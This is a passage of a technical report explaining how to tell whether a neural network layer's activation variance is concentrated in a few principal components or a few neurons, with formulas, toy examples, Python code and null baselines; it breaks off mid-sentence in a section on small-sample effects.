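# Subspace selection in neural networks: telling activations concentrated in a few principal components from activations concentrated in a few neurons

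## Neurons, directions and two kinds of concentration

In subspace selection, a neural network's internal activity varies across inputs mostly along a few directions, each of which mixes many neurons. Zhong and Andreas (2024) introduced the term in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* while explaining how a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) can learn tasks such as addition when its inner layers stay at their random starting values. They contrasted it with sparsification, in which a few individual neurons account for most of the variation. In both cases, a few numbers capture most of a layer's activity, so a test for low dimensionality alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, because individual neurons are the easiest thing to examine.

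### Activations, neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list it produces for one input is called a hidden activation. Language models work on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such list per token. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which can also be seen as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. In most of the models that Zhong and Andreas measured, $d$ was 1024.

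A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Neuron 17, for example, is the seventeenth entry for every input. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space, and its entries are weights on the neurons. The extent of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ is the weighted sum of its neuron values, $v^\top h = \sum_i v_i h_i$. Each neuron has its own direction, with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

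In a layer with only two neurons, each input can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first neuron's value running across and the second's running up. Moving right changes only the first neuron's value. Moving diagonally, up and to the right, raises both together, and that diagonal is a direction with a weight of about 0.71 on each neuron. The other diagonal, with weights 0.71 and −0.71, tracks the difference between them. The two diagonals locate every dot as exactly as the two neurons do, because switching from one pair to the other only rotates the axes by 45 degrees. But if the dots form a long, thin cloud along the first diagonal, a dot's position on that diagonal gives nearly all the information about where it is, more than either neuron's value gives alone.

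Interpretability researchers turned to directions because individual neurons were often hard to interpret. Some neurons do have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. In language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Directions are sometimes easier to interpret. With word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This suggests a direction for gender, which need not line up with any one coordinate.

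Definitions of "neuron" vary. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word for coordinates in a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from a rotated set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls every coordinate a neuron but treats neurons as meaningful only in a privileged basis. This report follows Zhong and Andreas, who call any entry of a hidden activation a neuron. Their broader definition lets us compare single coordinates with mixtures of coordinates in any vector, without deciding whether a given coordinate deserves attention.

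### Inside a transformer block

A transformer first assigns each token a vector, its embedding. This vector starts off the residual stream, a running sum at each token position, and the rest of the network consists of blocks that add to it. A block has two parts. Attention combines information from different positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Following Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out the normalisation steps as they do, a block turns the residual stream $h$ into $h_{\text{next}}$ like this:

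$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

A researcher can therefore collect hidden activations in several places. She can take the residual stream itself after any block, or the attention output, or the MLP output before it joins the sum. These all have the same length $d$. She can also look inside the MLP, which in its standard form computes

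$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The MLP hidden activations are the vector $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$, taken after the nonlinear function $\sigma$ and before $W_2$ maps it back to length $d$. Often $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This vector is usually much longer than the residual stream. In T5-Base, a text model studied at length in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022), the residual stream has 768 coordinates and the MLP hidden layer has 3,072.

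Most recent language models use a gated MLP instead. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $W_d\big((W_u x)\odot\sigma(W_g x)\big)$, where $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication and the hidden activation is the product that $W_d$ receives. In both versions $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, so there is more reason to treat MLP neurons as natural units than to treat residual stream coordinates that way.

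### Variance and principal components

Measuring how much a neuron varies requires running the network on many inputs and collecting the activations. The variance of a neuron is its average squared distance from its own mean over that dataset, so a neuron with a large but constant activation has zero variance. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero when neither pattern holds. The covariance matrix is a table of all the variances and covariances, with one row and one column per neuron.

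Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations in this matrix vary most, called the first principal component (PC1). It then finds the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and continues until it has $d$ directions ranked by variance. Turning the axes leaves the distances between dots unchanged, so the components' variances add up to the same total as the neurons' variances, and each component explains a fraction of that total. Pearson (1901) and Hotelling (1933) developed the method. Barez and colleagues note that Elman used it in 1991 to study a small recurrent network processing sentences word by word.

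Suppose both neurons have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so the cloud of activations stretches along the diagonal. PC1 lies along that diagonal and has variance 1.9 out of a total of 2, or 95%, while each neuron has 50%. If we rotate the cloud by 45 degrees so that it lies along the first neuron's axis, the first neuron has variance 1.9, the second has 0.1, their covariance is zero, and PC1 is the first neuron. The component variances are 1.9 and 0.1 in both cases, so they don't show how the cloud is oriented relative to the neurons.

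### Two kinds of concentration

The two clouds are small examples of subspace selection and sparsification. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a few directions span a subspace, which is the set of all points reachable by combining them (such as a sheet of paper inside a room). Zhong and Andreas used two numbers to tell the cases apart. The PC share is the fraction of total variance that the top $k$ principal components account for, and the neuron share is the fraction that the $k$ most variable neurons account for. They set $k$ to 10.

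Under sparsification, the PC share and the neuron share are both high. If ten neurons carry 95% of the variance, the top ten components must explain at least 95%, because they explain at least as much variance as any ten orthogonal directions, including those of individual neurons. Under subspace selection, the PC share is high but the neuron share is low. The PC share therefore shows whether the variance is concentrated at all, and the neuron share distinguishes the two patterns.

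If ten neurons in a layer of 1,000 account for 95% of the variance, a researcher could study which inputs drive each of the ten, ignore the other 990, and miss little of the variation. If the same share of the variance lies instead in ten directions that each spread over the whole layer, ten numbers per input still capture it, but each number is a weighted sum of up to 1,000 neurons. Each neuron's activation then mixes up to ten different quantities, so a list of what individual neurons respond to would not explain the layer.

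Neurons that share a low-dimensional subspace are correlated, so some of them predict others. In the diagonal cloud, the first neuron holds only half the variance, yet a straight-line fit from it accounts for 81% of the variance of the second. Likewise, ten suitable neurons out of the 1,000 might be enough to reconstruct most of the rest. But the reconstruction needs fitted weights, and those weights describe the subspace, so the researcher is still working with directions. A low neuron share shows that no small group of neurons carries the variance directly, though a small group may still hold much of the information.

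Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that researchers train to reconstruct a network's activations from a large learned set of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. An encoder converts the activation $h$ into a longer vector $z$ of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder $D$ adds up the corresponding directions to approximate $h$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. PCA can supply at most $d$ directions, all at right angles to one another, while an SAE usually learns several times $d$, with no restriction on the angles between them. As Barez and colleagues point out, only the coefficients are sparse, and every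 neuron may be active in the activation being reconstructed.

All of these methods describe how activations vary, but the network might not use the variation they pick out. The usual check is ablation. The experimenter replaces part of an activation, lets the rest of the computation run as normal, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the average value over many inputs, or (in the broader technique that Barez and colleagues call activation patching) the value from a run on an altered input. The effect is $M$ before the replacement minus $M$ after it, where $M$ is some score of the output, such as the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one. The part replaced can be a neuron or a direction. Subtracting $(v^\top h)\,v$ from $h$ sets the activation to zero along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

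### Three meanings of "sparse"

Zhong and Andreas use "sparsification" to mean that a few neurons carry most of the variance across a whole dataset. Much of the literature on "activation sparsity" instead measures per-input sparsity, which is how few neurons are active on any one input. With per-input sparsity, different inputs may use entirely different neurons.

Li and colleagues found that only a small fraction of MLP neurons are active in trained transformers with ReLU. At the start of training, about half the MLP hidden activations in T5-Base were nonzero, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average across layers had fallen to 2.7%, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. This sparsity can arise without meaningful data. When they trained an image model on purely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active.

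They also saw that such figures could arise if a few neurons fired on every input and the rest never fired. So they counted how often each neuron in the first MLP layer of a trained T5 fired over 409,600 token positions. A few were active around half the time, about 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time, and every neuron fired at least once. This rules out the extreme case, but it does not determine the neuron share, because firing rates do not measure variance. The remaining 6.5% of neurons, about 200 of them, could still carry a large part of the variance if their values were large enough.

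Activations can be sparse on every input without their variance being concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each input sets exactly one of them to 1 and the others to 0, with every neuron active equally often. The activations for each input are then about as sparse as they can be. But all the neurons have the same variance, so the top ten carry 10% of the total, and the top ten principal components explain barely more than that. The layer therefore shows neither sparsification nor subspace selection.

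Per-input sparsity remains common in current models. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the MLP hidden activations are zero in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model, which uses squared ReLU. The smoother activation functions in most gated MLPs give values that are near zero but rarely exactly zero, so Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed the smallest entries of each activation vector and measured how many could be removed before the model lost more than 1% of its accuracy. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, larger models generally tolerated the removal of more entries. These larger models also had activations with a lower effective dimension relative to their width, so evidence of sparsity is not evidence against low effective dimension, or vice versa.

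The third meaning concerns weights, the network's learned parameters, and comes from work on pruning. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and retrained them. Subnetworks with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer could match the full network, so Frankle and Carbin proposed that a dense, randomly initialised network already contains such a "winning ticket". Later work qualified this idea. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), nobody has shown that such subnetworks exist in general at random initialisation, though they do appear after a short period of ordinary training. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) argue from a toy setting that the geometry of features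 matters more than which weights remain after pruning.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) treats subnetworks made by deleting weights and those made by deleting neurons as two separate types. A network can lose 90% of its weights and still have every neuron varying from input to input. Zhong and Andreas write that the neuron share will be large if the computation is confined to a sparse subnetwork. That is a reasonable expectation when the subnetwork consists of a few neurons, but when it consists of a few weights scattered across all the neurons, the neuron share can be as low as in a dense network. A low neuron share is therefore evidence against computation confined to a few neurons, but it does not rule out a lottery-ticket subnetwork with few weights.

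## Computing the two variance shares

A few lines of code compute both shares from the same covariance matrix. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the input and interpreting the results.

### From activations to two curves

The researcher first picks a set of inputs and a place in the network. The inputs should resemble the ones she wants to draw conclusions about, since the activations of a layer that processes many kinds of text may vary along only a few directions if every input is an addition problem. Zhong and Andreas used randomly chosen inputs for each task and collected activations after the embedding and after every layer. In a language model, she must also decide which token positions to include. If she pools all positions, the differences between early and late positions count towards the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun,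 Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token of each sentence.

She then stacks the $n$ activations into a matrix with one row per activation and one column per neuron, and subtracts each column's mean from the entries in that column. Calling the result $\tilde H$, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\tilde H^\top \tilde H.$$

The diagonal entry $C_{jj}$ is the variance of neuron $j$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, meaning the directions $q$ that multiplication by $C$ only stretches, so that $Cq = \lambda q$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the activations along $q$. She sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, and does the same with the diagonal entries, $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_d$. The two shares are

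$$\text{PC share}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}, \qquad \text{neuron share}(k) = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_k}{s_1 + \dots + s_d}.$$

The denominators are the same number, the total variance. In Python, with the activations in an array `H`:

```
H = H - H.mean(axis=0)
C = H.T @ H / len(H)
pc = np.sort(np.linalg.eigvalsh(C))[::-1]
neuron = np.sort(np.diag(C))[::-1]
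pc_share = np.cumsum(pc) / pc.sum()
neuron_share = np.cumsum(neuron) / neuron.sum()
```

Plotting both shares against $k$ gives two curves that reach 100% at $k = d$. Neither can drop below the line $k/d$, because the average of the $k$ largest numbers in a list is at least the average of the whole list. With $k = 10$, this minimum is about 1% for a layer of 1,024 neurons and 7.8% for one of 128, and Zhong and Andreas measured models of both widths. A neuron share of 10% would be about ten times the minimum in the wide model but only about 1.3 times the minimum in the narrow one.

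### Why the neuron share never exceeds the PC share

Write $q_{ij}$ for the weight of component $i$ on neuron $j$. The variance of a neuron is a weighted sum of the component variances, $C_{jj} = \sum_i \lambda_i q_{ij}^2$. If $S$ is the set of the $k$ most variable neurons, their combined variance is

$$\sum_{j \in S} C_{jj} = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j \in S} q_{ij}^2.$$

Each $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1, because the squared weights of one component over all the neurons add up to 1. The $w_i$ add up to $k$, because the squared weights on one neuron over all the components also add up to 1. Under these constraints, the weighted sum of the eigenvalues is largest when $w_i = 1$ for the top $k$ and 0 for the rest. The total variance of the $k$ neurons therefore can't exceed $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$.

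This inequality is half of the Schur–Horn theorem. Dandapanthula (2023), in *A few interesting eigenvalue inequalities*, derives it differently, starting from the maximum variance that any $k$-dimensional subspace can capture.

Of the four combinations of high and low, then, only three can occur: a high neuron share with a low PC share is impossible.

The PC curve will lie above the neuron curve in almost any network, trained or untrained. The two curves coincide at every $k$ only if no two neurons are correlated, and correlations measured on a finite dataset are almost never exactly zero. A higher PC curve is therefore not enough to show subspace selection. The evidence has to come from the sizes of the two shares, compared with what chance alone would give.

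The other half of the theorem is the converse. If two sorted lists have the same total, and the first $k$ entries of one never add up to more than the first $k$ of the other, then some symmetric matrix has the first list as its diagonal and the second as its eigenvalues. The PC curve is therefore an upper bound on the neuron curve and does not constrain it further. For example, however unequal the component variances are, the activations can be rotated so that every neuron has the same variance.

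### Four layers with four neurons

Some layers small enough to work by hand show how the shares behave. Each has four neurons, and $k = 1$.

In the *shared signal* layer, a signal with variance 9 runs along the direction $(1,1,1,1)/2$, and every neuron adds independent noise with variance 0.25. The signal contributes a quarter of its variance, 2.25, to each neuron, so every neuron has variance 2.5 and every pair has covariance 2.25. PC1 lies along the signal and has variance 9.25. The other three components contain only noise, with variance 0.25 each. The total variance is 10, so the PC share is 92.5% and the neuron share is 25%, which makes this layer a small example of subspace selection.

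The *single-neuron signal* layer has the same signal and noise, but the signal runs along the first neuron. The covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 9.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so both shares are 92.5% and the layer counts as sparsified.

The *pure noise* layer has no signal, and each neuron varies independently with variance 0.25. Every direction has the same variance, so both shares are 25%, the minimum for one dimension out of four.

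The *one-at-a-time* layer is a four-neuron version of the previous section's 100-neuron example, in which exactly one neuron fires per input. Each neuron has mean ¼ and variance 3/16. The covariance between any two neurons is −1/16, negative because they never fire together. The four values always add up to 1, so there is no variance along $(1,1,1,1)/2$, and the other three components have variance ¼ each. The PC share is 33% and the neuron share is 25%, close to the values for pure noise.

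### Counting dimensions instead of fixing k

A share needs a choice of $k$. An alternative is to boil the whole list of variances down to an effective number of dimensions, which Del Giudice (2020) defines as the number of orthogonal dimensions, all with equal variance, that would be equivalent to the real ones. There are several ways of doing this. The most common in work on neural networks is the participation ratio,

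$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. Chun and colleagues point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank of the matrix (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) to $D + 1$. They also cite earlier neuroscience work in which a number of top components equal to the participation ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

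The formula also works on the list of neuron variances, where it gives an effective number of neurons. This is close to its original use. According to *Differential Functionalism* (2026), physicists use its reciprocal to tell whether a quantum state spreads over a whole material or is concentrated on a few sites. In the shared signal layer, the participation ratio is $10^2 / (9.25^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2) \approx 1.17$ for the components and $10^2 / (4 \times 2.5^2) = 4$ for the neurons. The variance takes up about one dimension, which involves all four neurons.

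| Layer | PC share, k = 1 | Neuron share, k = 1 | PR of components | PR of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | 92.5% | 25% | 1.17 | 4 |
| Single-neuron signal | 92.5% | 92.5% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Pure noise | 25% | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| One at a time | 33% | 25% | 3 | 4 |

The neurons' participation ratio is never smaller than the components', because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $C$, including the covariances, while the sum for the neurons includes only the squared diagonal entries. The difference comes entirely from correlations between neurons, so a gap between the two participation ratios is no more surprising than a gap between the two variance shares.

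The participation ratio can also describe a single component. The squared weights of PC1 on the neurons add up to 1, and their participation ratio counts the neurons PC1 spreads over. It is 4 for the shared signal and 1 for the single-neuron signal. This count is meaningful only if the component is well defined. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, notes that when two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two eigenvectors within their plane is equally good. In the pure noise layer, PC1 could therefore be one neuron or an even mixture of all four. The shares avoid this problem because they use only the eigenvalues.

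Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure based on entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get fractions $p_i$ that add up to 1, and compute

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

They proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the rank only when all the nonzero values are the same. The participation ratio squares the variances, which gives the large ones more weight, so the effective rank of a list is never below its participation ratio. For the shared signal layer, the effective rank is 1.42 and the participation ratio is 1.17.

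One of their examples covers cases between the shared signal and pure noise. Four neurons sit in a ring, each with variance 1. Neighbours have correlation $\rho$, and neurons on opposite sides have correlation $\rho^2$. The neuron share is 25% for every $\rho$, while the PC share is $(1 + |\rho|)^2/4$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the PC share is 56%, the effective rank is 3.08 and the participation ratio is 2.56. At $\rho = 0.9$, the PC share rises to 90%. There is no clear threshold between these values at which correlated neurons become a selected subspace.

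Published values are comparable only if the same quantities went into the formula. Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank on the singular values of any given matrix. These are the eigenvalues, and so variances, for a covariance matrix, but they are proportional to standard deviations for the centred activation matrix $\tilde H$. Both conventions are in frequent use, according to the blog post *Matrix Effective Rank*. Using standard deviations instead of variances raises the effective rank of the shared signal layer from 1.42 to 2.71. The term "effective rank" is also ambiguous, since *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, use the participation ratio to show that a network's last hidden layer becomes lower-dimensional when the network has to predict further ahead. But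 when they apply the ratio to a regression matrix, they use the singular values without squaring them.

Too few inputs make all these counts too low. With $n$ inputs there are at most $n - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues after centring, so eleven inputs guarantee a top-ten PC share of 100%. Chun and colleagues worked out the approximate size of the error for the participation ratio. With $P$ inputs, $Q$ recorded neurons and a true value $\gamma$, the measured value satisfies

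$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

assuming that all three are large and that the activations are centred and of roughly uniform size. A true value of 50, measured with 100 inputs and a very large number of neurons, would come out at about 33. The error arises because the sums in the formula include terms that pair an input with itself, and their corrected estimator averages over distinct inputs only.

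They tried it on the hidden layers of Llama 3, which have 4,096 neurons, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the neurons made almost no difference, as expected when all of them can be read. Correcting for the inputs made a large difference. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, although it still showed the dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

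### Choosing k or a threshold

Zhong and Andreas fixed $k$, but a researcher can instead fix a percentage of variance and report how many components are needed to reach it. Both choices rely on convention. *Competitive and Recreational Running Kinematics Examined Using Principal Components Analysis* gives 85% as an example and leaves the number to "the actual needs" of the study. *Constructing and evaluating the physical literacy index for college students in China* suggests 70–80% and keeps four components that together explain 78.7%.

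A fixed $k$ can miss a subspace with more than $k$ dimensions. If the activations in a layer of 1,024 neurons varied equally along 50 directions and not at all along the rest, the top ten components would hold only 20% of the variance, even though the activations used less than 5% of the layer's dimensions. Zhong and Andreas argue that a transformer can do modular addition in six dimensions, which is fewer than $k = 10$, but their construction for a retrieval task may need up to twice as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

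A variance threshold can count components from the tail of small variances. In the shared signal layer, one component is enough to reach 90% of the variance, but 95% takes two and 97% takes three, and the extra components are pure noise. A threshold does make it easy to compare components with neurons, since reaching 90% in that layer takes one component but all four neurons.

A dispute about text embeddings shows how much this choice can affect the interpretation. An earlier paper had plotted many language models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" on their first two principal components and described two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers on each of twelve topics and computed the whole cumulative variance curve. Two components held 25–41% of the variance, which seems concentrated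 for a space with hundreds of dimensions, but reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components, which seems spread out. Both figures come from the same smooth curves, so the best protection against picking the convenient one is to plot the curve and report more than one point on it.

The shares and the effective counts all divide by the total variance, so a layer that hardly responds to its inputs can have the same values as one that responds strongly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, for example, answers about time were among the most alike of the twelve topics, so their total variance was small. Yet when the topics were ranked from least to most diverse, time came 11th on effective rank and 12th on participation ratio, because the little variation that remained pointed in many directions. The total variance is worth reporting alongside the shares and effective counts.

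### Centring

Failing to subtract the mean can make activations look concentrated in a few principal components or a few neurons when they are not. If we add a constant 1.5 to every neuron in the pure noise layer, the activations vary exactly as before, but every entry of the uncentred version of $C$ increases by 2.25. This makes it identical to the covariance matrix of the shared signal layer, so the PC share computed from it is 92.5% and the neuron share is 25%. If we instead add a constant 3 to the first neuron only, the uncentred matrix is identical to the covariance matrix of the single-neuron signal layer. In both cases the large component is the mean activation, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about them.

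The mean subtracted here is each neuron's average over the inputs. One can also subtract each input's average over the neurons, but Chun and colleagues stress that this generally gives a different dimensionality. In the shared signal layer, the signal raises or lowers all four neurons together, so this second kind of centring removes it and leaves only noise in three dimensions, with shares of 33% and 25%.

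### Rescaling each neuron

Many users of PCA also divide each variable by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. *Seven confluence principles* gives an example with three variables in which doubling one of them changes the result of PCA on the covariance matrix but not on the correlation matrix. Rescaling makes sense when the scales are arbitrary or irrelevant to the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares the survey answers of 12,442 people with those of two language models standing in for them. It computes the participation ratio from correlations because the overall variance differed between the three sources and the question was how the 15 answers were related to one another.

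Rescaling makes the neuron share useless for telling sparsification from subspace selection, because every neuron then has variance 1 and the share is $k/d$ in every network. The single-neuron signal layer becomes indistinguishable from pure noise, with 25% on both measures. Zhong and Andreas don't state whether they rescaled, but their figures show that they didn't when computing the neuron share. With 1,024 rescaled neurons it would have been 0.98% every time, and the lowest value they report at that width is 1.5%.

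Raw variances can still be misleading because they depend on how each neuron is scaled. In an MLP with ReLU, we can multiply the weights and bias feeding into one neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This makes the neuron's activations ten times larger and its variance a hundred times larger, but leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to one neuron in the pure noise layer would raise the neuron share from 25% to 97%. A high neuron share in a ReLU layer may therefore reflect the scale that training happened to settle on, and is weak evidence of how much the network relies on those neurons.

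Computing the PC share both ways helps here. In the shared signal layer it is 92.5% with or without rescaling, because all the neurons had the same variance to begin with. In the single-neuron signal layer it falls from 92.5% to 25%. A PC share that survives rescaling comes from correlations among neurons and can't be the work of a few neurons with large values. (Neurons that never vary have to come out first, since their standard deviation is zero.)

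### Curved structure

Principal components are straight lines, but activations can follow a curve. If the activations of two neurons lie evenly around a circle, a single number, the angle, determines each point. But the two components have equal variance, so the top one explains only half. The one-at-a-time layer can be a more extreme case. If its four neurons fire at successive positions along a corridor, position alone determines the activation, yet the variance is spread equally across three dimensions. With 100 neurons, it would be spread across 99.

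This problem doesn't affect a high PC share, because activations that lie close to a small flat subspace are low-dimensional whatever shape they trace inside it. But when the PC share is low, the layer may be using many independent dimensions, or its activations may lie near a curved surface with only a few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas acknowledge that they looked only for linear subspaces.

One way to look for bending is to measure dimensionality locally. Chun and colleagues take one activation, keep only its neighbours within some radius, compute the participation ratio of those points, and repeat this for every activation. A curve looks straighter as the radius shrinks. On artificial data with added noise, their estimate approached the true number of underlying dimensions at the smallest radius. The correction for few inputs was essential because a ball that small may contain only a handful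 of points, and the estimate was too low without it.

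## What the shares should be compared with

Suppose a layer of 1,024 neurons has a top-ten PC share of 60% and a top-ten neuron share of 5%. These shares suggest subspace selection, but it's hard to be sure without knowing what they would be if the layer had no interesting structure. A layer can lack interesting structure in several ways, which lead to quite different shares.

Figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) show how much the comparison matters. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations, took from each SAE the group of directions that aligned unusually well with PC1, and measured the overlap between the subspaces these groups spanned, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). GPT-2 scored 0.683 and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.274. Random subspaces of the same sizes would score 0.592 in GPT-2, where the group spans more than half of the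 768 dimensions, and only 0.029 in Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B's score, though lower, is therefore much better evidence that the SAEs had found something in common.

### An even spread

The neuron share is at its minimum, $k/d$, when every neuron has the same variance. With $k = 10$, that is 0.98% for 1,024 neurons, 1.95% for 512 and 7.8% for 128. Neurons differ in variance for many reasons, including chance, so every real layer has a share above this minimum, and being above it shows very little. The 5% in the example is five times the minimum, but those differences could explain that too.

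### A random orientation

Recomputing the neuron share after rotating the principal components to random directions, while keeping their variances and the right angles between them, shows how large the share would be by chance. The rotated activations are just as low-dimensional as the real ones but have no special relationship to the neurons.

The simplest case is a signal with $r$ components of equal variance $\lambda$ and nothing else. The variance of neuron $j$ is then

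$$C_{jj} = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{r} q_{ij}^2,$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the weight of component $i$ on neuron $j$. The squared weights of each component add up to 1 over $d$ neurons, so they average $1/d$. When $d$ is large, the weights of a random direction behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Therefore $d\,C_{jj}/\lambda$ is approximately a sum of $r$ squared standard normal variables, which is a chi-square variable with $r$ degrees of freedom.

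A chi-square variable with $r$ degrees of freedom has mean $r$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2r}$. With $r = 1$, the standard deviation is 1.4 times the mean, so a few neurons have far more variance than average by chance. With $r = 10$, it is 0.45 times the mean, because each neuron's variance is a sum of ten independent terms and their random variation partly averages out.

The neuron share is the part of the total that the largest $k$ of these $d$ values hold. For $r = 1$ there is a short formula. Let $z$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in size with probability $k/d$, and let $\varphi$ be the normal density. Then

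$$\text{neuron share} \approx 2z\,\varphi(z) + \frac{k}{d}.$$

With $k = 10$ and $d = 1024$, $z$ is 2.58 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.0142, so the share is about 7.3% + 1.0% = 8.3%. Allowing for the finite number of neurons lowers it to 8.2%. The table gives the average values for the three widths at which Zhong and Andreas measured the shares. The random-orientation figures are this report's own calculation.

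| Neurons | Even spread | Random orientation, r = 10 | Random orientation, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.98% | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| 512 | 1.95% | 4.6% | 14% |
| 128 | 7.8% | 15% | 37% |

The chi-square distribution approximates the exact distribution of one squared weight, which is a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(d-1)/2$. Delisle and Tan use this beta distribution in choosing which SAE directions to count as aligned with PC1. Their cutoff is five times the median alignment, and about 13% of random directions would pass it.

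The $r = 1$ column gives the highest average neuron share that any set of component variances can produce. For any fixed orientation, the combined variance of the top $k$ neurons is a convex function of the component variances, and averaging over orientations preserves convexity. Making the component variances more equal can therefore only lower the average neuron share. At a width of 1,024, the random-orientation value always lies between 0.98% and 8.2%.

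The 5% in the example falls inside this range, and whether it means anything depends on how the 60% divides among the top ten components. If the ten have equal variance and the remaining 40% is spread evenly over the other directions, a random orientation would give a neuron share of about 1.9%. A measured 5% would then show that the components favour certain neurons. But if a single component holds nearly all of the 60%, a random orientation would give about 5.3%, and 5% is what one would expect from luck. The two shares alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher needs the whole list of component variances. Continuing the earlier code, where `pc` is that list:

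```
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d, k = len(pc), 10
null = []
for _ in range(100):
    Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, d)))
    s = np.sort(Q**2 @ pc)[::-1]
    null.append(s[:k].sum() / s.sum())
```

The 100 values also show how much the result varies between rotations. For a single component in 1,024 neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so a measured neuron share of 9% would still be unremarkable.

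Only a neuron share above the random-orientation range is evidence that the variance is aligned with neurons. Alignment does not imply sparsification, however. A layer with a PC share of 95% and a neuron share of 12% is more aligned than expected by chance, but 88% of its variance lies outside its ten most variable neurons. In a ReLU layer, the alignment may also result only from the arbitrary scale of a few neurons.

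A neuron share can also fall below the random-orientation value. The shared signal layer from the previous section has one strong component and only four neurons, and rotating it at random would give an average neuron share of 58%. Its actual share is 25%, because the signal gives all four neurons equal weight, which a random direction almost never does. The single-neuron signal layer has the same component variances, and therefore the same random-orientation value, but its neuron share is 92.5%.

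### Too few inputs

The PC share has a different weakness. PCA looks for the directions in which the data happen to vary most, and in a small dataset it will find some even when the true variance is the same in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, describes how far this goes. Suppose $d$ neurons vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, and the researcher collects $n$ inputs. If both numbers are large, nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues of the measured covariance matrix lie between

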